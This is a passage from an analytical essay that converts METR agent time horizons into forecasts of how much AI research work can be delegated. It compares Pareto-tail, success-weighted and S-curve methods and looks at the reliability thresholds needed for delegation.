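|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 1 hour | 27 | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| METR | 2 hours | 19 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| METR | 4 hours | 15 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| Developer study | 1 hour | 148 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
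| Developer study | 2 hours | 68 | 1.25 | 1.24 |
| Developer study | 4 hours | 21 | 1.87 | 2.18 |

The last column, which is not from Tadepalli, shows what his estimator would give if every doubling of task length contained the same number of hours, up to the longest task in the collection, with none beyond it. The logarithms would then be spread evenly from zero to ln(longest / c), so their average would be half of that and k would be 2 / ln(longest / c). For METR's tasks above four hours, this is 2 / ln(18.5 / 4), or 1.31.

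The two columns are close, and for the METR tasks at the lower cut-offs Tadepalli's figures are below the calculated ones. So the estimates look much as they would if long tasks accounted for as many hours of work as shorter ones and the collections stopped at 18.5 and 10 hours. The collections did stop early, because METR had no measured times for most of its longest tasks and had asked the developers for short issues. Tadepalli acknowledges that his METR sample has no measured length above 18.5 hours and that this cuts off the tail. The calculation suggests that the missing tasks could explain the entire apparent decline.

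1.31 could still be right. The tail may begin at four hours, as Tadepalli assumes, in which case the estimates at lower cut-offs include shorter tasks that follow a different pattern. Fifteen tasks are too few to tell. Even if they were a random draw from an exact Pareto tail, the estimate of k would have a standard error of at least 0.6.

GDPval's published figures give a k of 1.34 above eight hours. This is close to the main estimate of 1.31, but it counts tasks, whereas the main estimate counts hours. In an exact Pareto tail, the index by hours is exactly one lower than the index by tasks, because a task that is twice as long contributes twice as many hours. GDPval's 1.34 by tasks therefore corresponds to 0.34 by hours, so each doubling of the length threshold would reduce the hours in tasks above it by only about a fifth. Tadepalli notes that the GDPval figure is not directly comparable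 to his main estimate. If it has any bearing on AI research, it suggests a much heavier tail than his main estimate does, with an index below the bottom of his range.

Counting METR's tasks above four hours, rather than their hours, gives an index of 1.74. By the same rule, the index by hours should then be 0.74, but the estimator gives 1.31. The shortage of very long tasks would explain the difference, since it affects an estimate by hours more than one by tasks.

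All of this makes a k below 1.31 more plausible than one well above it. Later results should at least be tested with the low end of Tadepalli's range.

### Are test tasks a fair sample?

METR needs tasks of many different lengths to fit a success curve, regardless of how much time researchers spend on tasks of each length. It did not draw its tasks at random from a laboratory's work, so there is no particular reason for their lengths to match those of research tasks. Adding fifty one-hour tasks would shift the suite's distribution of lengths even if research stayed the same. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks do not perfectly represent the average stretch of intellectual work by researchers and software engineers.

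Cost also limits how long the tasks in the suite can be. Having four people attempt a 160-hour task at $100 an hour would cost $64,000 before bonuses, and some of them would probably fail. A designer with a fixed budget gets far more information from many shorter tasks. Favoring shorter tasks is sensible for a test of agents, but it makes the scarcity of month-long tasks in the suite very weak evidence of how scarce they are in research.

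Tadepalli still gives a good reason to use METR's tasks. METR measures the horizon on the same suite, so the horizon and the task lengths come from the same tasks, timed in the same way. Mixing sources can cause large errors. The people in the developer study knew their projects well, but METR's horizons are based on the times of outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders in METR's small comparison. If that ratio held for the developer study, its median issue, which took 1.2 hours, would be a 6- to 22-hour task on METR's scale. Comparing the study's raw times with METR's horizons would then greatly overstate what agents can do.

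Multiplying every task's length by the same factor would not change k, which depends only on the tasks' relative lengths. It would change the share of hours in tasks longer than any fixed length, such as the 10% in tasks over eight hours in the developer study. So k is safer to apply to another collection of tasks than the shares are, provided that the ratio between outsiders' and insiders' times is similar for short and long tasks. Nobody has shown that it is, and knowing a project could matter more in a long task, where there is more to know.

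Using one suite for both inputs solves the problem of units, but the result is still a share of METR's suite rather than of AI research. Tadepalli also defends his estimate by checking the tail against two collections unrelated to METR's test tasks. However, METR asked for short issues in one collection, and the other has no usable figure by hours, which weakens this check.

The alternative is to start from the work itself. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a US database of about 1,000 occupations and their tasks, but its entries are too broad for this purpose. One task it lists for computer research scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI researcher does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a list made for AI research, with more than sixty tasks in six categories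 that follow the research cycle. It includes work that is hard to turn into a test, such as monitoring a training run and fixing problems as they arise.

Epoch AI compiled the list from earlier literature and brainstorming, and presents it as a first attempt that researchers should correct. The list shows which kinds of work a test suite leaves out, but it has no durations or staff hours, so it cannot replace the METR tasks in the calculation. Durations would also be hard to assign. A training run can last for weeks, but the people watching it may only look in for a few minutes at a time, so the work could count as one task of several weeks or as hundreds of short ones.

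### Splitting long projects

The length of a task depends partly on where someone decides it begins and ends. Epoch AI's *Challenges in Predicting AI Automation* notes that economists define a task very generally. The economist David Autor defines it as "a unit of work activity that produces output", which fits a single calculation as well as a finished research project. If a manager can split a month-long project into four-hour jobs, its roughly 160 hours move from the long end of the distribution of task lengths to the short end, and an agent with a modest time horizon might do all the jobs.

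Splitting has a cost, though, because someone has to plan the pieces, describe each one, check the results and join them together. Suppose this takes a person one hour per piece. With 40 pieces of four hours each, the person spends 40 hours on a project that used to take 160, and saves 120. With 160 pieces of one hour each, the person spends 160 hours and saves nothing. With ten pieces of 16 hours each, the person spends only ten hours. The share of the original work that remains with people is

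overhead per piece / length of each piece

A longer horizon is therefore useful even for a project that divides neatly, because it allows larger pieces and leaves less work to join them. The formula also shows that the delegable share can be high even when delegating saves little time. The agent can do all 160 of the one-hour pieces, yet the team saves no time.

Many research projects do not divide so neatly. A researcher trying to find out why a model's training has become unstable cannot list forty independent jobs on the first day, because the result of each experiment determines the next. Whoever takes on the twentieth job has to learn what the first nineteen showed, and explaining that may take longer than doing the job. Some of the hardest hours may also go into deciding what the jobs should be, and splitting up the project does not remove those hours.

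METR's rule that a task is long only if its steps depend on one another gives a partial answer. Under this rule, a large batch of unrelated experiments would count as separate tasks, while the investigation of the unstable training run would count as one. The rule is harder to apply to the many projects that can be divided only with some loss, and two careful people could easily come up with different lengths for the same month of work.

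For its list, Epoch AI instead split a task whenever its parts might be automated at very different times. It split work that requires research judgment more finely, because people disagree about how soon AI will have that judgment. Unlike the general definition, this rule gives a reason to stop splitting. But the list is supposed to help forecast automation, and the rule already builds such a forecast into it, so anyone with different expectations would get different tasks.

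For estimating the delegable share, the most useful convention is to take tasks as people divide them now. The share refers to present human research hours, and laboratories already split projects among their staff. They have reason not to split them too finely, because that wastes time on meetings and handovers. But these divisions are designed for people. Agents can work in large numbers and start immediately, so it may be better to divide projects differently for them. A distribution of task lengths based on present divisions would then understate what people could delegate.

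How people split tasks also affects the tail index, k. Dividing every task into five equal parts would shorten the tasks but leave k unchanged, while splitting only tasks longer than two hours into pieces no longer than that would remove the tail. METR asked for something close to the second in the developer study. The k of 1.87 from that study is therefore a poor guide to how much research is in very long projects, and the high end of Tadepalli's range deserves less weight than the low end.

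### Anthropic's catalogue of its own research

Anthropic's catalogue of its model research, compiled by Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright, is the closest thing to a sample of real laboratory work. It gives each of 378 categories a weight in staff time and a rating of how far AI has automated it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents three measurements for the public to follow: the share of this work done by AI, the oversight of AI agents, and the use of computing power.

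Unlike the other collections, this catalogue has staff-time weights. They are based on hours that people worked at a leading laboratory, so nobody has to assume that a test suite has the right mix of tasks. But Anthropic has published neither the list of categories nor their individual ratings, so Tadepalli could not use the catalogue in his estimates.

Publishing the categories and their weights would let outsiders check which parts of the work METR's suite covers and how many hours fall outside it. Publishing the individual ratings too would let them add up the hours in the categories that agents already handle, without using task lengths. That total would be an independent check on the conversion from time horizons to the share of work agents can do now, but forecasting would still require a way to predict which categories they will handle next.

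Even the full catalogue might not give the distribution of task lengths, because staff time per category is different from time per task. The average category accounts for about 0.26% of staff time, which in a research staff of 1,000 is the full-time work of two to three people, or roughly 5,000 hours a year. The category would have the same weight whether those hours went to 5,000 one-hour repairs or to five 1,000-hour projects.

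Anthropic could fill this gap by recording how the hours in each category divide among tasks that take, say, under an hour, an hour to a day, a day to a week, and longer. Adding up the hours in each band would give the distribution directly, including tasks longer than those METR has timed. The company plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to internal data so that they can monitor measurements like these. They could publish the total for each band without revealing what any of the 378 categories are.

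## Turning a horizon into a share of research hours

The simplest conversion counts every task up to the agent's horizon as done and every longer task as not done, so the delegable share at horizon h is F(h), the fraction of research hours in tasks no longer than h. For the invented team that works 400 hours a month, an agent with a 16-hour horizon can do everything except the four 40-hour tasks. That covers 240 hours, or 60%. Any horizon from 10 hours to just under 40 gives the same share, and at 40 hours it jumps to 100%. A list of tasks always gives a step function like this, with the last step at the longest recorded task, so a forecast needs a smooth curve for long tasks.

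### Tadepalli's formula

Tadepalli gets such a curve from four assumptions: a research task's difficulty depends only on how long it takes a human, AI can do every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, each task is weighted by its hours, and above some task length h₀ the hours follow a Pareto tail with index k.

Under the first three assumptions, the work left to people is the share of hours in tasks longer than h, which is 1 − F(h). The Pareto tail turns this into

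share left to people = F₀ × (h / h₀)^(−k)

where F₀ is the share of hours in tasks longer than h₀. The delegable share is one minus the result. The formula holds only for horizons of at least h₀, because the Pareto assumption covers nothing shorter.

The logarithm of the share left to people is ln F₀ − k × ln(h / h₀), in which only h changes as agents improve. The share therefore shrinks at k times the growth rate of the horizon, and each doubling of the horizon cuts it by the same fraction, 1 − 2^(−k). That fraction is 60% for Tadepalli's main estimate of k, 1.31. It is 30% at the bottom of his range (0.52) and 73% at the top (1.87).

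The remaining human work halves every d/k months, where d is the horizon's doubling time in months. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months for METR's November update, so the remaining work halves in a little under three months if k = 1.31 and in about seven months if k = 0.52.

This rate doesn't depend on F₀, h₀ or the current horizon. Tadepalli's economic model needs only the rate, so he can ignore the choice between 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown equally fast. The share itself depends on all four numbers, so estimating how much work agents can take over now also requires getting the level of the horizon right.

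### A worked example

Take a horizon of 16 hours and Tadepalli's METR sample, in which 74% of the hours are in tasks longer than four hours. With k = 1.31, the share left to people is

0.74 × (16 / 4)^(−1.31) = 0.74 × 0.163 = 0.12

so the delegable share is 88%. Sixteen hours is METR's limit for reliable measurement on its January suite, and *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how coding agents change the economics of software, leaves models above it out of its trend lines.

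The fitted tail differs from the sample even within the range of the data. It puts 30% of the hours in tasks longer than eight hours, while the sample has 37%. At an eight-hour horizon, the formula would therefore give a delegable share of 70%, while a direct count gives 63%.

The next table varies F₀ and k while keeping the horizon at 16 hours. The 32% comes from METR's study of open-source developers, and 100% is the highest possible value.

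| Hours in tasks over 4 h (F₀) | k = 0.52 | k = 1.31 | k = 1.87 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32% | 84% | 95% | 98% |
| 74% | 64% | 88% | 94% |
| 100% | 51% | 84% | 93% |

F₀ makes little difference if k is high. Even if every research hour were in tasks longer than four hours, the share would be 84% with k = 1.31, because the assumed tail falls so steeply that few of those hours would be in tasks longer than 16 hours. With k = 0.52, the same change in F₀ lowers the share by 13 points.

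The k of 0.52 is a stress test here because it does not fit the METR sample above four hours. A Pareto tail with this index, starting at the one-hour cut-off used for the estimate, would put at most 49% of the hours in tasks longer than four hours, compared with 74% in the sample. But the sample lacks most of METR's longest tasks, so a good fit to it is not a strong reason to prefer a k of 1.31.

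An error in the horizon has a similarly large effect. Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon. With F₀ = 0.74 and k = 1.31, the delegable share is 49% at the lower end and 98% at the upper end. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error of a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the delegable share in the 16-hour example anywhere from 64% to 96%.

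Choices in the analysis also affect the result. METR (2026) corrected its curve fitting in March, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut lowers the figure in the example from 88% to 84%.

#### Three more doublings

If the best horizon was about 40 hours in November 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it passed 16 hours around the start of July. Three further doublings give the following shares, again with F₀ = 0.74:

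| Horizon | Date on this trend | k = 0.52 | k = 1.31 | k = 1.87 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | July 2026 | 64% | 88% | 94% |
| 32 hours | October 2026 | 75% | 95% | 98% |
| 64 hours | February 2027 | 82% | 98% | 99.6% |
| 128 hours | May 2027 | 88% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

With k = 0.52, agents reach 88% three doublings later than with k = 1.31, a delay of 11 months. After October, the work left to people falls from 4.9% to 0.8% of present hours, even though the middle column changes little. That drop matters a great deal for research speed if everything else has to wait for the remaining human work.

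All the rows after the first go beyond Tadepalli's longest measured task and depend entirely on the assumption that the tail continues the same way.

### Weighting tasks by the chance of success

The hard cut-off credits an agent with every task just below its horizon, although it fails almost half of them. It also gives no credit for longer tasks, some of which the agent completes. A softer conversion multiplies the hours at each task length by the agent's chance of success at that length and adds up the results:

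delegable share = sum over all lengths of (share of hours × chance of success)

The following table applies this to the 16-hour example, using METR's success curve with the slope of 0.6 from the earlier eight-hour example. Hours in tasks longer than four hours are distributed according to the Pareto tail. The other 26% of hours are in shorter tasks, and the calculation treats each of these as taking two hours.

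| Length of task | Share of hours | Average success | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4 hours | 26% | 86% | 22 points |
| 4 to 8 hours | 44% | 72% | 32 points |
| 8 to 16 hours | 18% | 59% | 10 points |
| 16 to 32 hours | 7% | 44% | 3 points |
| 32 to 64 hours | 3% | 30% | 1 point |
| Over 64 hours | 2% | 15% | 0.3 points |

The total is 69%, compared with 88% under the hard cut-off. Failures on tasks shorter than the horizon subtract 23 points, and successes on longer tasks add back only four. Treating all the short tasks as two-hour tasks makes little difference, since any other lengths under four hours would give a total between 66% and 72%.

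The two conversions do not always differ this much. At a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes, the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, both give 49%, because far more of the hours are then in tasks longer than the horizon and the partial credit for those makes up for the failures below it. As the horizon grows, the hard version moves ahead:

| Horizon | Hard cut-off | Weighted by success | Work left to people, weighted ÷ hard |
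|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 88% | 69% | 2.6 |
| 32 hours | 95% | 79% | 4.3 |
| 64 hours | 98% | 86% | 6.9 |
| 128 hours | 99.2% | 92% | 11 |

The gap between the two shares narrows as the horizon grows past 16 hours, but the ratio between the amounts of work left to people keeps growing. At a horizon of 128 hours, the weighted version leaves people with 11 times as much work as the other version.

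The reason is easiest to see in a form of the success curve used by Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

This is METR's curve with the slope expressed differently. A slope of 0.6 per doubling corresponds to b = 0.87. On tasks far below the horizon, the chance of failure is roughly (t / h)^b, so doubling the horizon multiplies it by 2^(−0.87), which removes only 45% of the failures. The hours in tasks above the horizon shrink faster, by 60% per doubling if k is 1.31. Eventually almost all the remaining human work is in tasks that agents can often do but sometimes fail, so the total can shrink no faster than those failures do.

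In the long run, the smaller of b and k therefore determines how fast the remaining work shrinks. In the example, each of the first three doublings of the horizon removes between 32% and 38% of the remaining work, and later doublings approach 45%. Tadepalli's formula, k times the growth rate of the horizon, overestimates the rate whenever the success curve is flatter than the tail, as it is here.

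The weighted version also makes the answer less sensitive to k. At a 16-hour horizon, it gives 56% for k = 0.52 and 72% for k = 1.87, while the hard cut-off gives 64% and 94%. The gap narrows because a k at the high end of Tadepalli's range moves hours from very long tasks to ten-hour ones, which helps less if the agent often fails ten-hour tasks too.

#### How sharp is the threshold?

Tadepalli defends the sharp threshold with a model from *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). In that model, an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, so its 50% horizon is a half-life. An agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of 16-hour tasks and 25% of 32-hour tasks.

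Under the model, an agent reaches a given success rate only on tasks up to a certain length, but it still fails many of the tasks below that length. Putting Ord's curve into the 16-hour example gives a weighted share of 73%, which is much closer to 69% than to 88%. His curve is somewhat steeper than the measured ones. It predicts an 80% horizon about a third as long as the 50% horizon, while in the GPT-5 figures that tdo relays, the 80% horizon is less than a fifth as long.

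An agent's success rate can fall gradually as tasks get longer even if the agent almost always succeeds or almost always fails on each individual task. GPT-5's repeated runs on tasks near its horizon suggested this pattern. Zhao proves that the success curve alone, however precisely METR measures it, cannot show how much of an agent's record is due to luck, while repeated runs of the same tasks can.

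Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in all four runs is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If the outcome depended only on the task, the two lengths would be equal. If all tasks of a given length were equally difficult and only luck varied, the four-run horizon would be about seven times shorter for a curve with b = 0.87. The measured ratio is closer to what we would expect if the outcome depended only on the task.

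The 69% is therefore mostly work that the agent can do fairly dependably, rather than work at which it has a middling chance of success. If a laboratory knows which tasks the agent can do dependably, 69% is a reasonable estimate of the share it can hand over.

### One scale of difficulty and an endless tail

Zhao suggests that agents may give such uniform results on each task because human time measures difficulty only loosely. Of two tasks that each take a person ten hours, one could be easy for an agent and the other almost impossible. Nguyen and Fithian find that human time predicts difficulty strongly on METR's software suite as a whole, but task difficulties still vary widely around their curve. The flat stretch they found between two and 30 minutes has little effect on the 16-hour example because the Pareto tail starts at four hours.

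METR's success curve already averages over easy and difficult tasks of each length, so random variation around the curve does not bias the weighted share. The share is biased if this variation differs between the test tasks and real research. Suppose agents could not do the work that fills a fifth of all research hours, no matter how short the task is. At a 16-hour horizon, the hard cut-off would then give 70% instead of 88%, and no growth in horizons could take the share above 80%. Tadepalli's formula does not account for such work, because in it a long enough horizon covers any task.

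The Pareto tail has the opposite problem at its far end. It never stops, so some work remains for people however long the horizon. Tadepalli acknowledges that this makes his model unsuitable for studying full automation. Real research projects are finite, and someone who thinks no task takes more than a year of work (2,000 hours) should cut the tail off there.

For k = 1.31, the cut makes no practical difference, because the formula puts only 0.02% of hours in tasks longer than the cut. For k = 0.52, it puts 3% there. With that value, agents would need a horizon of about 15,700 hours, or almost eight working years, to cover 99% of research hours without a cut, but only about 1,160 hours with one. At 3.6 months per doubling, the cut brings the date forward by more than a year. The low values of k fit the missing long tasks best, but their results depend most on how long the longest research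 tasks are, and none of Tadepalli's sources for research work records those tasks.

### The S-curve alternative

Other forecasters treat the automated fraction as an S-shaped function of effective compute rather than task length. Effective compute is a model's computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If new algorithms get the same performance from half the computing power, effective compute doubles on the same chips.

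Kwa set out a simple version in February 2026, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. In his model the automated fraction is

f = 1 / (1 + (E₅₀ / E)^v)

Here E is effective compute, E₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half of AI research, and v sets how quickly automation increases as models improve. The formula has the same shape as METR's success curve, with effective compute in place of the horizon and all research tasks in place of tasks of one length.

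Kwa sets the curve with two judgments. He puts the automated fraction in January 2026 at 25% to 50%, and he assumes that raising that fraction from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. David Rein, his colleague at METR, would put the lower figure at about eight. Kwa calls his inputs "basically educated guesses", drawn from other models and from asking around.

Kwa assumes that algorithmic efficiency was growing fivefold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so effective compute was growing 13-fold. In a simplified calculation with the middle of his guessed range for v, this multiplies the odds of automation, f / (1 − f), by about 2.5 a year. Starting from 37.5%, the middle of his guessed range for the fraction automated, f reaches 99% after 5.7 years, in the autumn of 2031. The ends of his range for v give dates from about the start of 2029 to the spring of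 2034.

His full model also accounts for automation speeding up the improvement of algorithms and for computing power growing more slowly after 2029. His summary gives late 2032 as the median date for more than 99% automation, though he writes mid-2032 further down. The result depends most on v and on how quickly improvements to algorithms get harder to find.

#### Anchoring the curve with a horizon

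The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which Kwa simplified, has 33 parameters to his model's eight. It treats coding separately from research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Its original version also used time horizons, but not to count the hours in tasks of each length. The forecasters guessed what horizon would be enough to automate all of a company's coding, extended METR's trend to that horizon, and read off the effective compute required. An S-curve then gave the share of coding tasks automated at each level of effective compute up to that point. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so AI reaches full coding automation at a finite level of effective compute.

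Choosing the horizon is the difficult part. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo cut his median requirement from an 80% horizon of three years to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. At the four-month doubling time he then expected, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

Kwa leaves horizons out because the older model depends on them so strongly. Changing the parameter for whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier can move the model's forecast of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. He considers the time horizon too poorly defined to settle that parameter. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) came to share much of this criticism in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. They wrote in August that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to full coding automation, and they now prefer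 to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

#### How the two routes compare

Under Kwa's formula, once most work is automated, people's share of it is roughly (E₅₀ / E)^v, a power law like Tadepalli's. If horizons grow as a power of effective compute, the two routes describe the same process, and v can be translated into k.

Horizons were growing 6.9-fold a year on the post-2023 trend when Kwa wrote. k would have to be about 0.47 for the work left to people to shrink 2.5-fold in the same year. The ends of Kwa's range for v correspond to k values of 0.32 and 0.89. Kwa's guesses agree with the bottom of Tadepalli's range but are far from the main estimate there, 1.31. Kokotajlo's one-year requirement also suggests a low k, although it concerns coding alone. An 80% horizon of one year implies a 50% horizon of about five years, but with k = 1.31 the hard cut-off reaches 99% at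 only 107 hours.

The difference shows within a year. In January 2026, when the best measured horizon was 5 hours 20 minutes, the hard cut-off with k = 1.31 gave a share of 49%, just inside Kwa's range. By November, with a 40-hour horizon, it gave 96%. At the growth rates he assumed for January, Kwa's curve would have risen to about 57% by then, with a range of 36% to 82%. The version weighted by success gives 82%, the top of that range.

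The dates at which the methods reach 99% show the same disagreement. The horizon figures assume that F₀ = 0.74 and that the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months.

| Method | Horizon needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cut-off, k = 1.87 | 40 hours | November 2026 |
| Hard cut-off, k = 1.31 | 107 hours | April 2027 |
| Weighted by success, k = 1.31 | about 2,000 hours | July 2028 |
| Hard cut-off, k = 0.52, endless tail | about 15,700 hours | June 2029 |
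| Kwa's model, median | not used | 2032 |

Outsiders can check much of the horizon route, which is an advantage. METR measures the horizons of public models, and anyone who doubts the duration distribution can collect more task times and recalculate the share. The route also predicts which tasks agents will take over next, since it assumes that automation moves from short tasks to long ones. Kwa's fraction doesn't show which tasks those are, and nobody has measured it well for even one date. He suggests estimating v partly from a guess at the distribution of task lengths, which would make his model depend on the horizon route's least certain input.

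The S-curve has the advantage of starting from what AI contributes to actual research, including any work with no counterpart in METR's suite of test tasks. If those tasks match research poorly, a share based on horizons is distorted from the start. An S-curve fitted to a correct figure for today would avoid that error, and only its slope would remain in doubt. Two good measurements of the automated fraction, a year apart, would largely determine the slope.

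Recent evidence suggests that Kwa's slope was too gentle. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, examined METR's assessment of Anthropic and concluded that AI was already progressing 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of that much acceleration by November. They all now expect an AI that could replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, which would make Kwa's median about five years late. This forecast rests largely on one assessment of one company. But it is closer to the hard cut-off's date of April 2027 than to any of the later dates in the table, even though the hard cut-off is the cruder method and a k of 1.31 is probably too high.

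## How reliable an agent must be before work is delegated

The hard cut-off in the 16-hour example counts a task as delegable once the agent has a 50% chance of completing it. Toby Ord notes in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that METR chose 50% because a horizon is easiest to estimate at that level, and that useful work may require 80%, 99% or far more. At 50%, successes and failures are equally common, so a modest number of tasks is enough to show where the success curve crosses that level. At 99%, the estimate would depend on a few rare failures. Whether a researcher should delegate a task depends instead on the resources an attempt uses and the damage a failure would do.

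### The break-even success rate

Suppose a researcher could do a task herself in t hours. If she gives it to an agent, she spends s hours writing instructions and c hours checking the result, and if the agent has failed, she does the task after all. With a success rate of p, her expected time is

s + c + (1 − p) × t

This is less than t whenever

p > (s + c) / t

Delegating a four-hour task saves time at any success rate above 12.5% if instructing the agent and checking its work take half an hour in total. Half an hour might be enough when the task is to make a piece of code run faster, because a timer and a few tests can check the result. If instructing and checking take three hours, perhaps because the researcher has to retrace every step of an analysis, the agent must succeed more than 75% of the time.

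| Agent's success rate | Time saved with half an hour of overhead | Time saved with three hours of overhead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 hours | none (1 hour lost) |
| 80% | 2.7 hours | 0.2 hours |
| 95% | 3.3 hours | 0.8 hours |

The labour saved, as a fraction of the task's length, is the agent's success rate p minus the break-even rate. An agent that barely exceeds the break-even rate therefore saves almost no labour, so a sensible reliability threshold is some way above it.

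The break-even rate also depends on task length. With a fixed half-hour of overhead, it is 50% for a one-hour task and 3% for a 16-hour one, and a task of less than half an hour is never worth delegating. So some of the short tasks that agents do best are poor candidates for delegation. Overhead usually grows with the task, though. If checking always takes a quarter as long as the work, the break-even rate can't fall below 25%, however long the task is.

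### Missed errors and repeated attempts

This calculation assumes that the check catches every failure. Suppose it misses a fraction m of them, and each missed failure later costs L hours. The condition becomes

p > 1 − (t − s − c) / ((1 − m) × t + m × L)

Suppose the check misses one failure in ten, and a colleague spends a 40-hour week building on each missed one before anyone notices. The break-even success rate for the four-hour task then rises from 12.5% to 54% with half an hour of overhead, and from 75% to 87% with three hours.

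An agent must be more reliable if its work goes unchecked. If the half-hour consists of 15 minutes of instructions and 15 minutes of checking, a researcher who leaves out the checking needs an agent that succeeds 91% of the time. If an unchecked failure would lose her about 190 hours, more than a month's work, she needs 98%. Kwa gives the same figure in his January note for METR for tasks that are both critical and hard to verify. The threshold can be much lower for critical tasks that are easy to verify.

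The formula also assumes that the researcher never makes mistakes herself. If she would have made some undetected errors, the agent's errors count only to the extent that they exceed hers, so the threshold is lower.

Letting the agent try again can also raise the success rate. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 50% success rate would succeed at least once in three attempts 87.5% of the time. But GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never solved another third. If it solves each of the remaining tasks half the time, three attempts raise its success rate from 50% to only 62.5%, and more attempts can't raise it above 67%.

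Each failure also makes it more likely that the agent can never solve the task. In this example, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 17% after one failure, 10% after two and 6% after three. Since the instructions are already written, another attempt takes only the time needed to check it. It is worthwhile when its chance of success exceeds c / t, which is 6.25% for a four-hour task with a 15-minute check. A third attempt is therefore worthwhile, but a fourth falls just short. If each check takes two and a half hours, even a second attempt wastes time.

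Repeated attempts also increase the chance of accepting a wrong answer. If a check misses one failure in ten and the agent cannot do the task, that chance rises from 10% with one attempt to 27% with up to three. Retrying works best where a program can check the answers, as in METR's suite, and helps least where failures are hard to recognize.

### How far the horizon falls

Thresholds of 80% or so are therefore reasonable for work that takes long to check or does damage when it goes wrong. How much a higher threshold shortens the horizon depends on the shape of the success curve. Under Ord's model of a constant failure rate, the chance of success is

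p = 2^(−t / h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Ord's rationale is that a long task is a chain of steps and the agent has to get through every one. The horizon at success rate q is h × ln(q) / ln(0.5), which is 0.32 of the 50% horizon at 80%, 0.15 at 90% and 0.0145 at 99%.

In the 16-hour example, the 80% horizon is about 5.2 hours. With the same duration distribution as before, the share left to people is

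0.74 × (5.15 / 4)^(−1.31) = 0.53

The share of work that can be delegated is 47%, compared with 88% at a 50% reliability threshold. At a 99% threshold, the time horizon is 14 minutes, and tasks that short make up hardly any of the work hours.

METR's fitted horizons usually show a wider gap than this. On the original suite, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Claude Sonnet 3.7's horizon was 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 3.9. For OpenAI's o3, tdo cites 92 and 20 minutes, a ratio of 4.6, and GPT-5's ratio was 5.5. Alexander Barry's March 2026 analysis for METR implies an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, a tenth of its 12-hour horizon at 50%.

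The next table applies several gaps to the 16-hour example. The delay is the time between the 50% horizon reaching a given length and the 80% horizon reaching it, if horizons double every 3.6 months.

| Gap between 50% and 80% horizons | 80% horizon | Delegable share | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (Ord's model) | 5.2 hours | 47% | 6 months |
| 5.5 (GPT-5, original suite) | 2.9 hours | under 26% | 9 months |
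| 10 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 1.6 hours | under 26% | 12 months |
| 12 | 1.3 hours | under 26% | 13 months |

Any gap wider than four brings the 80% horizon below four hours, where the Pareto formula no longer applies. Tasks shorter than four hours contain 26% of the hours in METR's sample, so the share must be below 26%. The drop from 47% is steep because, under the assumed tail, 44% of all hours are in tasks of four to eight hours.

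These figures apply to a laboratory that knows only how long a task is, but the success-weighted 69% is still the better guide if the laboratory knows which tasks its agents do reliably.

#### Why the measured gap may be too wide

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from METR's curve fitting. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail even these. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When Barry changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

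The fitting mistake that METR corrected in March had also flattened the curves. Zhao refitted the original data, and the resulting slopes for GPT-5 and o3 imply gaps of only about 3.5 and 3.7. But on the newer suite, Zhao's slopes imply a gap of more than four for nine of the ten strongest models.

Errors in the human times also widen the gap. Barry estimates that 80% of the expert guesses are within a factor of four of the true time, so some tasks that METR lists as short are actually long. Agents fail these tasks more often, which makes them look unreliable on short work. Barry's rough correction reduces Opus 4.6's gap from about ten to six, and to about five with other curves. Five and six are better estimates than ten or twelve, but they still put the delegable share under 26% at an 80% threshold.

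### Tests of the constant failure rate

Ord offered his model as a starting point. Comparing the two by eye, he judged that it fitted the data about as well as METR's curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. He did not test this formally or claim that the model would hold for other tasks. He also noticed that people's results did not follow it. People succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where the constant failure rate assumed by his model would give less than 1%.

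In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which in this notation is

p = 2^(−(t / h)^a)

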